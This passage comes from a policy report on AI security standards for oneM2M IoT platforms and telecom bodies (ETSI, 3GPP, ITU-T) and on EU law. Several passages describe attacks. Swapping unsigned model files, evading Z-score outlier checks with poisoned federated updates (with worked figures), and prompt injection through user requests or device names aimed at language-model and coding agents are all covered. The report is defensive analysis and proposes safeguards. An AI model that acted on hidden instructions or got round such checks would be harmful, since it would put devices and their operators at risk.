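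In this design, the data scientist stores the model in a repository. The model's record must include its version, the software used to train it and the type of algorithm. It can also include a description, sample inputs and outputs, and either the model file or a web address for the file. Access policies can limit who reads or changes the record.

The record has no field for a hash or a signature. Anyone with permission to update it could replace the file and leave the version number unchanged. The platform logs the time of the record's last change, which might alert a careful administrator. But if the record contains only a web address, an intruder on the server hosting the file can replace the file without changing the record or its logged time.

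A company could put the hash that EN 304 223 requires for shared models in the free-text description, but a gateway from another manufacturer wouldn't be programmed to look for it there.

The record also has no dedicated field for the model's training data, although one of the concepts in TR-0068 listed the datasets for training, validation and testing. Without such a list, a company that discovers a hijacked sensor can't tell from the repository which models were trained on the sensor's readings.

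#### Deploying it to the gateway

To deploy the model, the company creates a deployment record for the gateway. The platform notifies the gateway, which fetches the model and starts it. Identity and access rights prevent a stranger from sending the gateway a different model.

The deployment record specifies which model to run, where to find its input and where to store its results. The model's identifier is fixed once the record is created, but the file it refers to and the input can still change. An intruder with permission to update the record could point the model at a set of old, harmless readings. The model would work correctly but never give a warning, and checking its hash would not reveal the tampering. The intruder could also use the record to stop the model.

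In Jeong and colleagues' proposal, the platform changes a model's status to "running" when an application sends the command to run it, without requiring confirmation from the gateway. The record would therefore be an unreliable guide to what the gateway is doing. If malware on the gateway had disabled the model, the company's staff could still see it listed as running.

#### Using the prediction

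The gateway stores its prediction on the platform, and the valve application reads it. oneM2M can ensure that only the gateway writes predictions and that only authorised applications read them. These controls let the valve application identify which gateway made the prediction, but they don't show whether the model was trained on false readings.

The company can reduce the risk in its own application. For example, it could close the valve whenever either the model or a second turbidity sensor gives a warning, though this would cause more false alarms.

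### Federated learning and generated commands

The newest work item, WI-0124, is dated 19 March 2026 and proposes a series of guides for developers (oneM2M, 2026). Its supporters are Sejong University, SBS, Exacta GSS, KETI and Deutsche Telekom. The guides will be Technical Reports, so they will not add requirements. But developers often copy the examples in a guide, and two of the three planned topics include checks that could stop some attacks.

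#### Outliers in federated learning

One guide will explain how gateways can do federated learning with only existing oneM2M resources. The gateways store their updates on the platform, so its ordinary access rights can control who contributes. To protect against bad updates, oneM2M plans to detect outliers with Z-scores.

A Z-score is a value's distance from the mean, divided by the standard deviation. In the earlier example of nine honest updates of +1 and an attacker's −19, the mean is −1 and the standard deviation is 6, so the attacker's Z-score is (−19 + 1)/6 = −3.

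A common rule rejects values whose Z-score is above 3 or below −3, and this update would just pass. A more extreme update would pass too, because the attacker's own value inflates the standard deviation used to compute its Z-score. If the attacker sent −1,900, the standard deviation would rise to about 570 and the Z-score would again be −3. With *n* participants, no Z-score can be further from zero than √(*n* − 1), which is 3 for ten gateways.

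A Z-score limit of 2 would catch the single attacker but miss four attackers who all send −19 alongside six honest gateways, because their Z-scores would be only −1.2. The scope of WI-0124 doesn't specify the limit or what the Z-score will measure, so the guide's writers can still avoid these problems. They could measure each update's distance from the median, as some robust aggregation rules for IoT devices do, or at least warn developers not to rely on Z-scores in small groups, although a lone extreme update stands out clearly in a group of 100 gateways.

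#### Commands from a language model

Another guide will cover language models that turn a person's request into a command for a device. Before the platform carries out the command, a program will compare it with oneM2M's description of the device. If the description limits a heater to between 5 and 30 degrees, for example, the program will reject a command to set it to 300. The language model can then try to correct the command.

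This should catch many accidental errors, and it doesn't depend on the language model's judgement. It offers much less protection against prompt injection, since "unlock the front door" is a valid command for a lock. The correction step could help an attacker by turning an impossible command into a possible one. In the network tests by Shayoni and colleagues, the check that stopped every attack compared the proposed action with a record of what a person had approved. A oneM2M platform could use a similar check for doors, valves and other risky devices, while letting the language model control lamps freely.

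Training these language models is less exposed to poisoning than training on sensor readings. oneM2M plans to generate all the valid commands from the device descriptions and have a second language model write matching requests. An attacker would need to tamper with the descriptions or the second model, which is harder than falsifying a sensor's readings by putting its probe in a cup of water.

#### Software written by a coding agent

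The third guide raises the most serious security questions. It will describe a coding agent that writes, tests and deploys the software connecting new kinds of devices to the platform. In the most ambitious version, the agent does this on its own whenever it discovers an unknown device. A stranger could then cause new code to run on the platform by switching on a device nearby. If the agent reads the device's name or description, the stranger could also hide instructions in that text. oneM2M mentions testing the code but doesn't mention human approval or a sandbox. An operator who follows this guide should add both, at least until the agent has a good record.

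### Whether the reference to ISG SAI had any effect

The next table shows where each text mentions ETSI's Securing AI group and what protection it offers for models or their data.

| Text | Date | Mentions ISG SAI or TC SAI? | Protection for models or their data |
|---|---|---|---|
| TR 103 675 | December 2020 | No | Alerts for readings outside a set range |
| TR 103 674 | February 2021 | No | Proposals for trust records and cross-checks |
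| WI-0105 | June 2021, revised April 2023 | Yes, ISG SAI | None specified |
| TR-0068 | August 2023 | No | Remarks on data integrity in an annex |
| KETI's contribution to TR-0071 | November 2025 | No | Access policies for model records |
| Scope of WI-0124 | March 2026 | No | Outlier detection and checks on commands |

On this evidence, coordination between oneM2M and ISG SAI didn't go beyond a reference. ISG SAI appears only in the work item that committed oneM2M to considering it, and TR-0068, the study that was supposed to follow, has no requirement on the security of models. Letters or meetings between the two groups may have influenced individual engineers in ways that these texts don't record.

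WI-0105 lists SmartM2M's work alongside that of ISG SAI. oneM2M cited the SmartM2M reports and adopted one of their examples, probably because SmartM2M offered functions written for oneM2M's own architecture, which engineers could use almost unchanged. ISG SAI wrote for every industry. Someone would have had to translate its advice on data integrity, for example, into new attributes and procedures for a oneM2M platform, and WI-0105 did not assign that task to anyone.

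One can reasonably argue that oneM2M doesn't need such requirements. A platform stores and forwards data for many industries, and it can't check whether a turbidity of 0.5 is plausible at a particular pumping station. The water company can, and EN 304 223 already requires companies to check their training data. Strict rules in the platform could also reject unusual readings that are real, such as the first signs of a burst pipe.

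This argument was stronger when platforms only passed readings along. Under TR-0068's proposals, the platform itself would merge the readings, fill the gaps, start the training and distribute the model. It would also be the only system that receives readings from all the sensors, so it would be a good place to compare them. It could mark a suspicious reading and let the application decide what to do with it, so that the signs of a burst pipe would not be lost.

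Some improvements would need no knowledge of the industry. For example, oneM2M could add a hash, a signature and a link to the training dataset to the model record. The gateway would verify the hash and signature before starting a model, and the link would let a company find every model trained on data from a hijacked sensor. If TR-0071 is still open to contributions, another proposal of the kind KETI submitted in November 2025 would be enough to start the discussion.

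## How do the telecom standards bodies coordinate on AI security?

oneM2M's one-line reference to ISG SAI is an example of the lightest kind of coordination. Standards bodies also write to each other, share members, republish each other's texts and meet in coordination groups. The next table lists what each channel can and cannot achieve.

| Channel | What it can do | What it cannot do |
|---|---|---|
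| Liaison statement | Put a question on another group's agenda | Make the group answer or act |
| Shared member or rapporteur | Bring knowledge and draft text into both groups | Commit either group to anything |
| Normative reference | Make anyone who conforms to one document apply another | Make the other body keep its text suitable |
| Informative reference | Point readers to related work | Make anyone read or apply it |
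| Republication | Give another body's text the status of an ETSI document | Let an ETSI committee change the text |
| Coordination group | Tell groups about each other's plans | Stop or merge their work |

ETSI's telecom report, TR 104 051, is a good test of these channels because 3GPP works on the same networks. ETSI wrote in the report's scope that "Harmonisation with 3GPP work in SA1, SA2, and SA3 is anticipated". SA1 defines the services that a mobile network should offer, SA2 designs the architecture and SA3 handles security.

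### How ETSI wrote its telecom report

An annex to the report records changes to the draft from September 2023. The next table combines them with other dates.

| Date | Step |
|---|---|
| September 2023 | ISG SAI adds text on network monitoring and generative AI, and writes to 3GPP |
| October 2023 | ETSI announces that the ISG will close |
| November 2023 | The ISG approves more text |
| December 2023 | The new committee, TC SAI, adds text on machine-learning functions in operators' networks |
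| January 2024 | ETSI records the draft's conversion from a Group Report to a Technical Report |
| June 2025 | ETSI publishes the report |

The ISG handed over the draft because its second term was about to end. According to ETSI (2023), the group itself proposed closing and passing its work to a committee.

The annex has no entries for the 17 months before publication, but somebody probably edited the text in that time, because the bibliography lists two other committee reports by the numbers ETSI gave them on publication in July 2024 and January 2025. The scope still refers to "this proposed work item", so the sentence about harmonisation probably dates from before the work began, and ETSI did not update it to say whether any harmonisation took place.

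### The letter to 3GPP

The sender of a liaison statement marks it "for action" or "for information" for each recipient, and can set a deadline. In 2019, for example, ETSI marked its statement to the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF) about the new ISG "for information", so the IETF did not need to reply.

On 18 September 2023, ISG SAI approved a letter to 3GPP about "potential collaboration" with SA3 and with SA5, which handles network management. It sent the letter (ETSI, 2023) to both groups and their parent group for action, but set no deadline. It did not address the letter to SA1 or SA2, the other two groups in the telecom report's scope. The letter and the first recorded change to the telecom report have document numbers from the same series, "18a", so the ISG's engineers were probably working on both at the same time.

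The International Telecommunication Union (ITU) received a copy of ETSI's letter to 3GPP, and its record of the correspondence lists no reply. This is weak evidence that 3GPP ignored the letter, since 3GPP could have answered ETSI without copying the ITU.

The letter was poorly timed. SA3 had put its study of AI in the radio network under change control in June, so the ISG was late if it wanted to shape that study. Four weeks after the ISG approved the letter, ETSI announced that the ISG would close. The ITU's security group did not have the letter on its agenda until a meeting that began on 20 February 2024, after the ISG had become a committee.

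TC SAI then sent its own letters. In February 2024, Cadzow listed the recipients as CEN-CENELEC's AI committee, the EU's cybersecurity agency, the European Commission's research centre and several ETSI committees. He did not list 3GPP. The new committee may have assumed that the ISG's letter was enough, or the contact may have lapsed when the ISG closed.

### What happens to a letter at SA3

SA3 decides for itself how to handle incoming letters. Its record of a May 2023 meeting marks some as "replied to", some as "postponed" and others as "noted", which normally means the group read the letter and took no further action (3GPP (2023)). SA3 cannot make other bodies act on its letters either. In 3GPP's *Reply LS on SCTP-AUTH and DTLS* (2023), it asked an IETF group to respond by 1 December about the security of a transport protocol, but it could not have penalised the IETF if it missed the date.

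SA3 does correspond with ETSI committees when it needs something from them. 3GPP's *LS reply to LS on secure storage and processing of credentials* (2025) is a draft answer to TC SET, ETSI's committee for secure elements such as SIM cards. The draft concerns storing secret keys on ambient IoT devices, which run on very little power, and thanks TC SET for an earlier reply on the subject.

The difference is probably due to the letters' subjects. SA3 was studying ambient IoT and needed to settle how such devices store keys, while a letter about potential collaboration required no decision from it.

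The two groups could have discussed specific questions about AI. In November 2024, SA3 was considering a requirement from 3GPP's radio group on securing the data that phones collect for AI models, and wanted to know what it meant, including the part about integrity. TC SAI was about to publish its report on the data supply chain, which deals with the integrity of training data. But SA3's draft response, *Reply LS on AIML data collection* (2024), is addressed to the radio group, with copies to five other 3GPP groups and nobody outside 3GPP.

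### Engineers who work in both groups

ETSI's telecom report still contains a good deal of 3GPP knowledge, much of which probably came through Alec Brusilovsky, an engineer at the wireless technology company InterDigital. According to his 3GPP candidate profile, he had contributed to SA3 since 2005 and was vice chair of ISG SAI. MyChesCo's *InterDigital's Alec Brusilovsky elected vice chair of the ETSI Industry Specification Group* adds that he led the ISG's study of AI in telecom as rapporteur, the person who manages a document's drafting.

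The report's designs for sending a model to a phone show the connection. Two of its three diagrams carry a 2020 InterDigital copyright notice, so the company apparently drew them before ETSI's recorded work on the report began. The designs also derive their keys with 3GPP methods, such as AKMA, which a regular participant in SA3 would know well.

In November 2023, Brusilovsky was one of five candidates for two SA3 vice chair posts, according to 3GPP's *SA3#113 / Elections 6 to 10 November 2023* (2023). Winning would briefly have made him vice chair of both groups, but SA3's members chose Alf Zugenmaier of NTT DOCOMO and Marcus Wong of OPPO (3GPP's *SA3#113 / Elections results 7 November 2023* (2023)).

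Engineers from a company that belongs to more than one standards body represent the company, not those bodies. InterDigital took part in 3GPP through ATIS, the North American standards body, rather than through ETSI, and ETSI could not have instructed Brusilovsky to present the telecom report to SA3. A link that depends on a shared member also ends when the engineer changes jobs or the employer loses interest.

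Tony Rutkowski, another TC SAI rapporteur, is an example of how well the channel can work. He has an address at the Center for Internet Security, which maintains a widely used list of security measures called the Critical Security Controls. In *ETSI AI Security Technical Committee (SAI) Work Items 001 and 002*, he presented two reports he was preparing for the committee, one of them on those controls. ETSI published that report in 2025 as TR 104 030.

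A company or institute that already has a text and wants others to use it has good reason to do the drafting. This saves the committee time, but it also makes the committee's output depend partly on what its members bring. If no member's employer cares about a subject, such as a poisoned update from a legitimate training client, there may be nobody to write about it.

### References and republished texts

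A normative reference is the strongest link between two documents, because a company has to apply both to conform to the first. This can also be a problem, as when companies needed 21 outside documents to apply TS 104 223, the first version of ETSI's baseline requirements. The telecom report has no normative references.

The ETSI document has 11 informative references, including four to 3GPP documents on network analytics, management analytics and the use of AI in the radio network. SA3's three studies of AI security are listed only in the bibliography, and the text does not discuss them. An operator can therefore read about how a model might be sent to a phone without learning that 3GPP already has rules on which vendors may fetch a model inside the core network.

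ETSI cites the 3GPP specification TS 23.228 for the NWDAF but gives the title of TS 23.288, the correct reference, which specifies network analytics. TS 23.228 describes the IP Multimedia Subsystem, which carries voice calls over a data network. The error does little harm because readers who search for the title will find the right document.

The mistake is, however, weak evidence that nobody from SA2 checked the report, although ETSI had expected to harmonise it with SA2's work. SA2 is responsible for both specifications, so one of its engineers would probably have noticed the mistake. The ISG changed the reference list, among other parts, in September 2023, so the mistake may have survived for 21 months.

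The telecom report doesn't cite TS 104 223 either, although TC SAI wrote both and ETSI published the requirements two months earlier. The report describes the poisoning of a load-balancing model without referring operators to the committee's requirement to check training data. The committee had a draft of the requirements by December 2024, so a rapporteur could have added the reference in time.

ETSI is a partner in both 3GPP and oneM2M and also republishes their documents under its own numbers. 3GPP's TS 38.423, on the interface between base stations, became ETSI TS 138 423, and the telecom report cites it under that number. ETSI republished oneM2M's study of AI in the same way. A buyer can then cite an ETSI document in a contract, which is convenient for public authorities that prefer European standards bodies.

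ETSI republishes 3GPP specifications without rewriting them, so an ETSI cover does not show that TC SAI has read a specification or approved its rules on models. If TC SAI found a gap in 3GPP's security specification, it could not fix it in the ETSI edition. Members of SA3 would have to agree on a change to the original, and ETSI would then publish the new version.

### Coordination inside ETSI

ETSI also has to coordinate its own groups. *Securing Artificial Intelligence (SAI_TC); Global Ecosystem* (2024), a draft of ETSI TR 104 029, names TC SAI and a subgroup of the Operational Co-ordination Group as the two principal forums for AI. ETSI's groups use the subgroup to exchange views and information about their AI activities.

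According to the draft, another 39 ETSI groups have 176 AI work items between them. With TC SAI, that makes 40 groups and 780 possible pairs, so a common meeting is clearly more practical than letters between groups. However, ETSI describes the subgroup only as a place for exchanging information. That description doesn't give it the power to decide which group should do a task or to stop two groups from doing the same work.

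The figure of 176 is a poor measure of work on AI security, because it includes AI work of every kind. The list of groups is also imprecise. It has 40 names instead of 39, and one of them is ISG SAI, TC SAI's predecessor. It counts four parts of ETSI's group on network virtualisation separately and includes oneM2M, which is a partnership. Still, the figures show that AI work is spread across most of ETSI.

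These numbers are from December 2024 and may have changed, because TC SAI updates the document at each meeting, according to Cadzow in *Polish presidency AI workshop*.

In the introduction to its draft directory, ETSI observes that insularity is common among the bodies working on AI. The draft's entry on 3GPP is an example. It lists nine AI work items, two of them twice, but omits the three SA3 studies on AI security. TC SAI, the committee responsible for the draft, included all three studies in the telecom report it was preparing at the same time.

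### ITU-T's strategy group

TC SAI has exchanged letters more regularly with the ITU, the United Nations agency for telecommunications. Study Group 17 (SG17) handles security in the ITU's standards sector, ITU-T. At a meeting from 8 to 17 April 2025, SG17 set up a correspondence group, which works mainly between meetings, to write a strategy for AI security in telecommunications.

SG17 announced its correspondence group on strategy in ITU-T's *LS on the establishment of the Correspondence Group on SG17 Strategy* (2025). The recipients included ETSI's group, two committees of the international standards organisations ISO and IEC, and nine other ITU-T study groups. SG17 sent the letter for information only, as shown in the copy for ITU-T's advisory group, *LS/i on the establishment of the Correspondence Group on SG17 Strategy* (2025).

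ITU-T's *LS on the progress of the Correspondence Group on SG17 Strategy* (2026) explains that the strategy is meant to make SG17 the lead study group for AI security within ITU-T and to have it coordinate with other organisations. SG17 would have to settle its lead role with the other study groups, and even with their agreement it could not tell ETSI or 3GPP to give up any work.

The correspondence with TC SAI developed as follows, according to records at the ITU:

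| Date | From | To | Subject |
|---|---|---|---|
| 26 September 2025 | TC SAI | SG17 | TC SAI's activities, including the approval procedure for EN 304 223 |
| 11 December 2025 | SG17 | TC SAI | Reply with an overview of SG17's work on AI security |
| 11 December 2025 | SG17 | TC SAI and others | Progress of the strategy group |
| 11 December 2025 | SG17 | "ETSI ISG SAI" and others | A new report on how to evaluate the security of AI agents |
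| 18 March 2026 | TC SAI | SG17 | Reply to all three letters |

SG17's first reply came three days after ETSI had adopted EN 304 223, so any comments on the text would have been too late. Study groups meet only a few times a year and usually approve letters at their meetings, so an exchange of letters can easily take longer than the decision it concerns.

SG17 addressed its letter about AI agents to the ISG, which had become a committee, TC SAI, two years earlier. SG17 used the right name in two other letters that day. TC SAI still received the letter and replied, but because of the mistake, a search of the records for "TC SAI" would miss part of the exchange.

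SG17 received at least one other reply to its strategy letter, from SG2, the study group for network operation and management. The ITU posted the reply in February 2026 as ITU-T's *LS/i/r on progress of the Correspondence Group on SG17 Strategy* (2026). SG17 also wrote to the IETF's leadership in January 2026. This time it marked the letter for action, attached a draft of the strategy and asked for feedback by 9 March. The IETF lists the request as "Action Taken". These records show that the groups dealt with the letters, but the titles don't indicate whether anyone endorsed SG17 as the leader or objected.

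SG17's letters do not list 3GPP as a recipient, which is odd because the strategy concerns AI security in telecommunications. SG17 may have written to 3GPP separately, as it did to the IETF. If it didn't, 3GPP, the partnership that writes the binding security rules for 5G, received no formal invitation to comment.

### GSMA and SC 42

Other natural partners for TC SAI would be GSMA, which represents the world's mobile operators, and SC 42, the joint AI committee of ISO and IEC. TC SAI's contacts with both appear to be indirect.

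ETSI says GSMA's Fraud and Security Working Group works closely with SA3, but mentions no exchange between GSMA and TC SAI. Such an exchange would be useful because GSMA's members run live networks and would be among the first to notice an attack on a load-balancing model, and TC SAI has written a format for reporting such incidents. A letter asking GSMA to try the format on a few invented cases would give both groups something specific to discuss.

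SC 42 also received SG17's letters about the strategy group and AI agents, in one case through its working group on trustworthiness. Committees that receive the same letter learn about the sender's plans, but they don't have to compare their own. Neither SC 42 nor GSMA appears in Cadzow's list as a recipient of TC SAI's first letters.

### Duplication and sector-specific work

Overlapping work causes problems for vendors and operators. SG17 is preparing a report on evaluating the security of AI agents, and TC SAI already has one on security testing of AI. If the two recommend different methods, a vendor of an agent that repairs networks may have to run both sets of tests, and an operator won't be able to compare the results. Small companies are affected most. According to Rutkowski's slides, more than 40 forums develop techniques, standards or practices for AI. If one engineer can follow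 four of them properly, a company would need at least ten engineers to follow them all.

One general document can't replace the work of the sector groups. A poisoned model is the same problem in a home camera and in a mobile core, but the camera maker may need to filter images, while the operator needs to know which core function should store each client's updates. SA3 has the expertise to decide that, which TC SAI mostly lacks. oneM2M's lack of requirements on model security also suggests that general advice has little effect on its own.

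Some overlap between the bodies' work is useful. ETSI's telecom report describes designs for delivering models to phones, which 3GPP's rules leave out. If ETSI had avoided AI security because 3GPP was already working on it, neither body would have covered these designs.

The most sensible division of labour would be for TC SAI to define attacks, terms and test methods once, and for 3GPP and oneM2M to turn them into rules for their own systems. TC SAI has already tried something similar within its own field with TR 104 159, which applies the principles of EN 304 223 to generative AI and adds more prescriptive specifications where necessary, according to TelecomTV's *ETSI releases world-leading standard for securing AI*.

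A telecom counterpart could extend the requirement to check training data so that it covers federated learning in the 5G core, with exact rules for storing and comparing clients' updates. An ETSI text would not bind 3GPP, so a company that belongs to both groups would have to propose the rules to SA3 as a change to its security specification. SA3 might reject the proposal, but it would have exact wording to vote on or amend.

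## Which laws give these standards force?

EU law does not require a camera maker or a mobile operator to follow EN 304 223. EU product laws usually set general duties, such as making a product resistant to attack, and let companies choose how to meet them. A company can prove compliance much more easily by following a harmonised standard, meaning one that the European Commission has recognised for the relevant law, but EN 304 223 does not appear to have that status.

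### How a standard gains legal effect

A voluntary standard becomes a harmonised one in four steps:

1. The Commission sends a standardisation request to one or more of the three European standards organisations: CEN, CENELEC (for electrical products) and ETSI.
2. The organisation writes the standard, and national standards bodies comment and vote on it.
3. The Commission checks the text against the law and cites it in the Official Journal, sometimes with restrictions.
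4. Authorities then presume that a product that follows the standard meets the legal requirements it covers.

The harmonised standard remains voluntary. A maker that follows it can point to its test records, while one that uses another method has to show why that method is good enough. Under some laws, a maker that follows the standard also doesn't have to hire an outside assessor.

ETSI (2025) compares its own work with the AI Act in TR 104 065 and notes that a standards body cannot make a standard harmonised by its own decision. The "EN" prefix therefore does not show that a standard is harmonised. The Commission addressed its AI Act request to CEN and CENELEC, and ETSI's committee had started no work items to answer it. In May 2026, the Estonian catalogue entry for ETSI's EN 304 223 listed "None" under related directives or regulations. The Official Journal is the definitive place to check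 whether a standard has been cited, but without a request there is little basis for a citation.

A company that meets all 49 of the standard's mandatory ("shall") provisions therefore gets no presumption of conformity with the AI Act, though its threat analysis and test reports are still useful evidence. The word "aligned" can also mislead buyers. ETSI describes TS 104 008, its method for continuing assessment, as "aligned with the EU AI Act", but using the method gives a company no legal advantage.

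### Article 15 and the high-risk test

The AI Act places its main security duty on the providers of high-risk AI systems. A provider is whoever develops a system, or has it developed, and sells it or puts it into service under its own name. Article 15 requires the system to have an appropriate level of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity throughout its life. The provider must also state the system's accuracy in the instructions for use.

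Article 15(5) of the EU AI Act requires providers to take measures, where appropriate, to prevent, detect, respond to, resolve and control data poisoning, model poisoning, adversarial examples, confidentiality attacks and model flaws. Like EN 304 223, it does not specify how strong an attack the system must withstand.

The Act can classify a system as high-risk in two ways that matter here. Annex III lists sensitive uses, including safety components in the management and operation of critical digital infrastructure, which covers public mobile networks. Article 6(1) covers AI in products that already have their own EU safety laws, such as radio equipment. It applies only if the AI is a safety component or the product itself, and the product requires third-party assessment.

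Both routes depend heavily on the term "safety component", which the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026), known as the Omnibus, redefined. A component now qualifies if it meets either of two conditions:

- Its intended purpose is to prevent or reduce risks to the health and safety of persons or property.
- Its failure or malfunction endangers the health and safety of persons or property.

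Under the Omnibus's introductory recitals, the provider determines the purpose, but purposes such as convenience, automation and performance optimisation do not count. Cooley's *Digital AI Omnibus Delays Key Deadlines, Introduces New Rules* rightly concludes that a function that only optimises performance is exempt from the high-risk duties if its failure poses no health or safety risk. The second condition, concerning the risk from failure, therefore still applies whatever purpose the provider states in the manual.

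For critical infrastructure, recital 55 of the original Act adds that components used solely for cybersecurity should not qualify as safety components. This probably exempts an operator's intrusion detector, which spares the operator paperwork but also means that Article 15 does not require the detector to resist poisoning.

The Commission has issued draft guidelines on classification under Article 6, according to Paul, Weiss' *Next Stop on the Digital Omnibus*.

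### The laws on connected devices

The Cyber Resilience Act covers hardware and software sold in the EU that can connect to a device or network. Manufacturers must assess a product's cybersecurity risks, deliver it without known exploitable vulnerabilities, protect its data and programs against tampering, and list its software components. They must also handle vulnerabilities for at least five years, unless people are likely to use the product for less time. If attackers actively exploit a vulnerability, manufacturers must send the authorities a first warning within 24 hours of learning of it.

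A high-risk system that meets the Cyber Resilience Act's essential requirements also meets the cybersecurity part of Article 15, but only as far as the manufacturer's EU declaration of conformity covers it. If a declaration covered passwords, encryption and updates but not adversarial inputs, the manufacturer would still have to show separately how the model resists evasion. It would also have to prove accuracy and robustness separately, because the rule covers only cybersecurity.

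The Radio Equipment Directive has applied cybersecurity rules to internet-connected wireless devices since 1 August 2025. These devices must not harm the network or misuse its resources. Those that process personal data must protect it, and those that transfer money must protect against fraud. The three parts of EN 18031 correspond to these duties, and the Commission cited all three parts in January 2025.

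That citation came with restrictions. For example, EN 18031 gives no presumption of conformity if the user can choose not to set a password where the standard relies on one, so the manufacturer then needs an outside assessor. The standard covers access control, secure updates, storage and communication, so a device can pass even if a printed pattern causes its machine-learning model to give a wrong output.

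### Dates after the Omnibus

The Omnibus took effect on 27 July 2026. It postponed the AI Act's high-risk duties, mainly because the harmonised standards were late, but did not change the dates of the other two laws.

| Date | What begins to apply |
|---|---|
| 1 August 2025 | The Radio Equipment Directive's cybersecurity rules |
| 11 September 2026 | Reporting under the Cyber Resilience Act |
| 2 December 2027 | AI Act duties for high-risk uses in Annex III, including critical infrastructure |
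| 11 December 2027 | The Cyber Resilience Act's other duties for manufacturers |
| 2 August 2028 | AI Act duties for high-risk AI in regulated products |

If a company lawfully sells one unit of a high-risk AI system before the relevant date, it can keep selling the same type and model afterwards without meeting the new duties, until it significantly changes the design. A maker that launches a camera in July 2028 could therefore sell the same model for years.

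The Omnibus does not specify whether retraining counts as a significant design change. Switching to a new kind of neural network that also recognises faces surely would. A quarterly update that changes only the model's parameters is harder to classify, because the model's behaviour can change considerably while the design documents stay the same. A company that relies on the exemption should record what each update changed and how the new model performed.

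Systems for public authorities have a final deadline of 2 August 2030. This deadline is in the paragraph on systems already in use or on the market, although Cooley presents it as a general extension. A vendor that launches a new high-risk system for a public authority in 2029 therefore should not rely on it.

### The standard that JTC 21 is writing

CEN and CENELEC gave the request for AI Act standards to their joint committee on AI, JTC 21. The Commission's Joint Research Centre reported in 2024 that the request covered ten aspects of AI and that drafting was slower than expected, partly because the committees struggled to agree on the scope of new work.

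The cybersecurity standard, prEN 18282, is a draft, as the "pr" indicates. Work on it began in October 2024, according to the project page of DIN, the German standards body (*Artificial intelligence*, 2026). The draft, CEN-CENELEC's *Artificial intelligence* (2026), went out to national bodies and others for comment, a stage called public enquiry, from 15 May to 14 July 2026. According to its cover, it may not yet be called a European Standard.

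The next stage would normally be a formal vote, but CEN-CENELEC's *Update on CEN and CENELEC’s Decision to Accelerate the Development of Standards* (2025) describes a temporary measure that lets the committee skip it after a positive enquiry. Comments from the enquiry then have to wait for the next version. If JTC 21 uses this measure for prEN 18282, the first published standard could contain mistakes that commenters have already pointed out. Companies would still get the presumption of conformity only after the Commission cites the standard.

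| | EN 304 223 | prEN 18282 |
|---|---|---|
| Author | ETSI's TC SAI | CEN-CENELEC's JTC 21 |
| Status | Published European Standard | Draft, enquiry closed in July 2026 |
| Main scope | Any AI system intended for deployment | High-risk AI systems, though others can use it |
| Main audience | Developers, operators, data custodians and users | Providers of high-risk systems |
| Ordinary IT security | Included | Left to other standards |
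| Organisation | 13 principles across the life cycle | Risk analysis, then measures for each kind of attack |
| Presumption under the AI Act | None | Possible after citation |

The draft follows Article 15(5) closely. For each of the five problems in that article, it has separate clauses on preventing, detecting, responding to, resolving and controlling attacks. It also has clauses on acceptance criteria and on how much a tester should assume the attacker knows, both of which EN 304 223 leaves open. CEN-CENELEC promises "objective criteria" for judging whether a measure is adequate. If the final criteria are specific enough, different testers should reach similar verdicts.

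If a technique isn't "reasonably attainable", the draft lets a provider use another measure and justify it in the technical documentation. This exception is sensible for a small device that cannot run a second model as a check, but assessors will have to make sure that providers don't use it just to save money.

Companies would also have to keep track of the two standards' different vocabularies. In the JTC 21 draft, "model poisoning" means tampering with ready-made components used in training. This is a third meaning, in addition to those in ETSI's problem statement and NIST's taxonomy. An event that could compromise security but has not yet done so is an "incident" in the draft, but in ETSI's reporting format it is a "hazard" if it could lead to harm.

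ETSI still has some influence on the AI Act standards. According to ETSI, an agreement lets its experts and JTC 21's attend each other's related meetings, and JTC 21 can cite ETSI's specifications. ETSI has a more direct role under the Cyber Resilience Act, because the Commission sent its request for standards under that act to all three organisations.

### The gaps ETSI found

TR 104 065 compares the AI Act with ETSI's work article by article. The table shows the gaps and partial coverage that matter most for connected systems.

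| AI Act | What ETSI offers | What is missing or unsettled |
|---|---|---|
| Article 12, logs | Protection of logs on computing platforms | A detailed record of every decision could overload a fast system |
| Article 14, human oversight | A principle on human responsibility | Methods for highly autonomous systems are still under study |
| Article 15, accuracy and security | Baseline requirements and advice on mitigation | Only initial work on metrics |
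| Article 18, keeping documents for ten years | General security controls | No specific coverage |
| Article 40, harmonised standards | Help for other standards bodies | No harmonised standards for the Act |

The entry on Article 14 affects self-healing networks. ETSI warns that the duty of human oversight may keep some autonomous systems, especially AI agents, off the market. It suggests that functional safety, the practice of keeping machines safe when parts fail, might allow reasonable oversight without a person approving each action. This would suit an operator that wants repairs in seconds, but the idea is still under study.

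TR 104 065 is less convincing where it reports a match. For example, it links the disposal principle in TS 104 223, the forerunner of EN 304 223, to Articles 9, 10 and 15 without explaining which duties disposal would satisfy. Cadzow says that TS 104 223 and ETSI's other work map to most of the Act's requirements. This shows that ETSI's work and the Act address the same subjects, but ETSI warns that following a mapped document does not guarantee compliance with the corresponding article. The comparison is from May 2025, so the dates it gives for the high-risk duties are also outdated.

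### A wireless camera with a person detector

The camera already has to meet the Radio Equipment Directive's rules on networks and personal data. The maker can use the first two parts of EN 18031 and, if none of the restrictions apply, do its own assessment of the camera.

The Cyber Resilience Act's reporting duties have applied since September 2026, including for cameras sold earlier. Its remaining duties will apply to cameras that makers place on the market from 11 December 2027. The law classes security cameras as "important" products, so makers can assess them without an outside body only if they fully apply suitable harmonised standards or an equivalent that the law recognises. The required risk assessment should also cover the detector, since it is part of the product.

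Whether Article 15 applies is much less clear. The first question is what the maker sells the detector for:

- If it only announces parcel deliveries, it serves convenience and is probably not a safety component.
- If it warns parents that a toddler is near a swimming pool, its purpose is to protect health and safety, so it probably is one.
- If it warns of burglars, the answer depends on whether theft is a risk to the "safety" of property, which the definition does not settle.

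The pool camera's maker then has to work out whether the camera "requires" third-party assessment under the Radio Equipment Directive. That law lets makers assess their own products if they apply the right harmonised standards. Recital 20 of the Omnibus confirms that a product containing high-risk AI can keep this option, which suggests that self-assessment alone doesn't take a product out of the high-risk class. The recital is less clear about when a product with this option counts as requiring third-party assessment. The maker would be wise to prepare for Article 15 by 2 August 2028.

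Some of these duties may shrink before then. By 2 August 2027, the Commission must specify where existing product laws protect people at least as well as the AI Act, so that companies need not meet the same requirement twice.

A detector that only reports "person" does not identify anyone. Adding face recognition could bring it under Annex III, which also lists remote biometric identification. Either way, the household has no duties as a user under the AI Act, because the Act's definition of a deployer (a person or organisation that uses an AI system) excludes personal, non-professional use.

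### An operator's model that reroutes traffic

A mobile network is critical digital infrastructure, but this does not make every model in it high-risk. A model's likely classification depends on what the model does.

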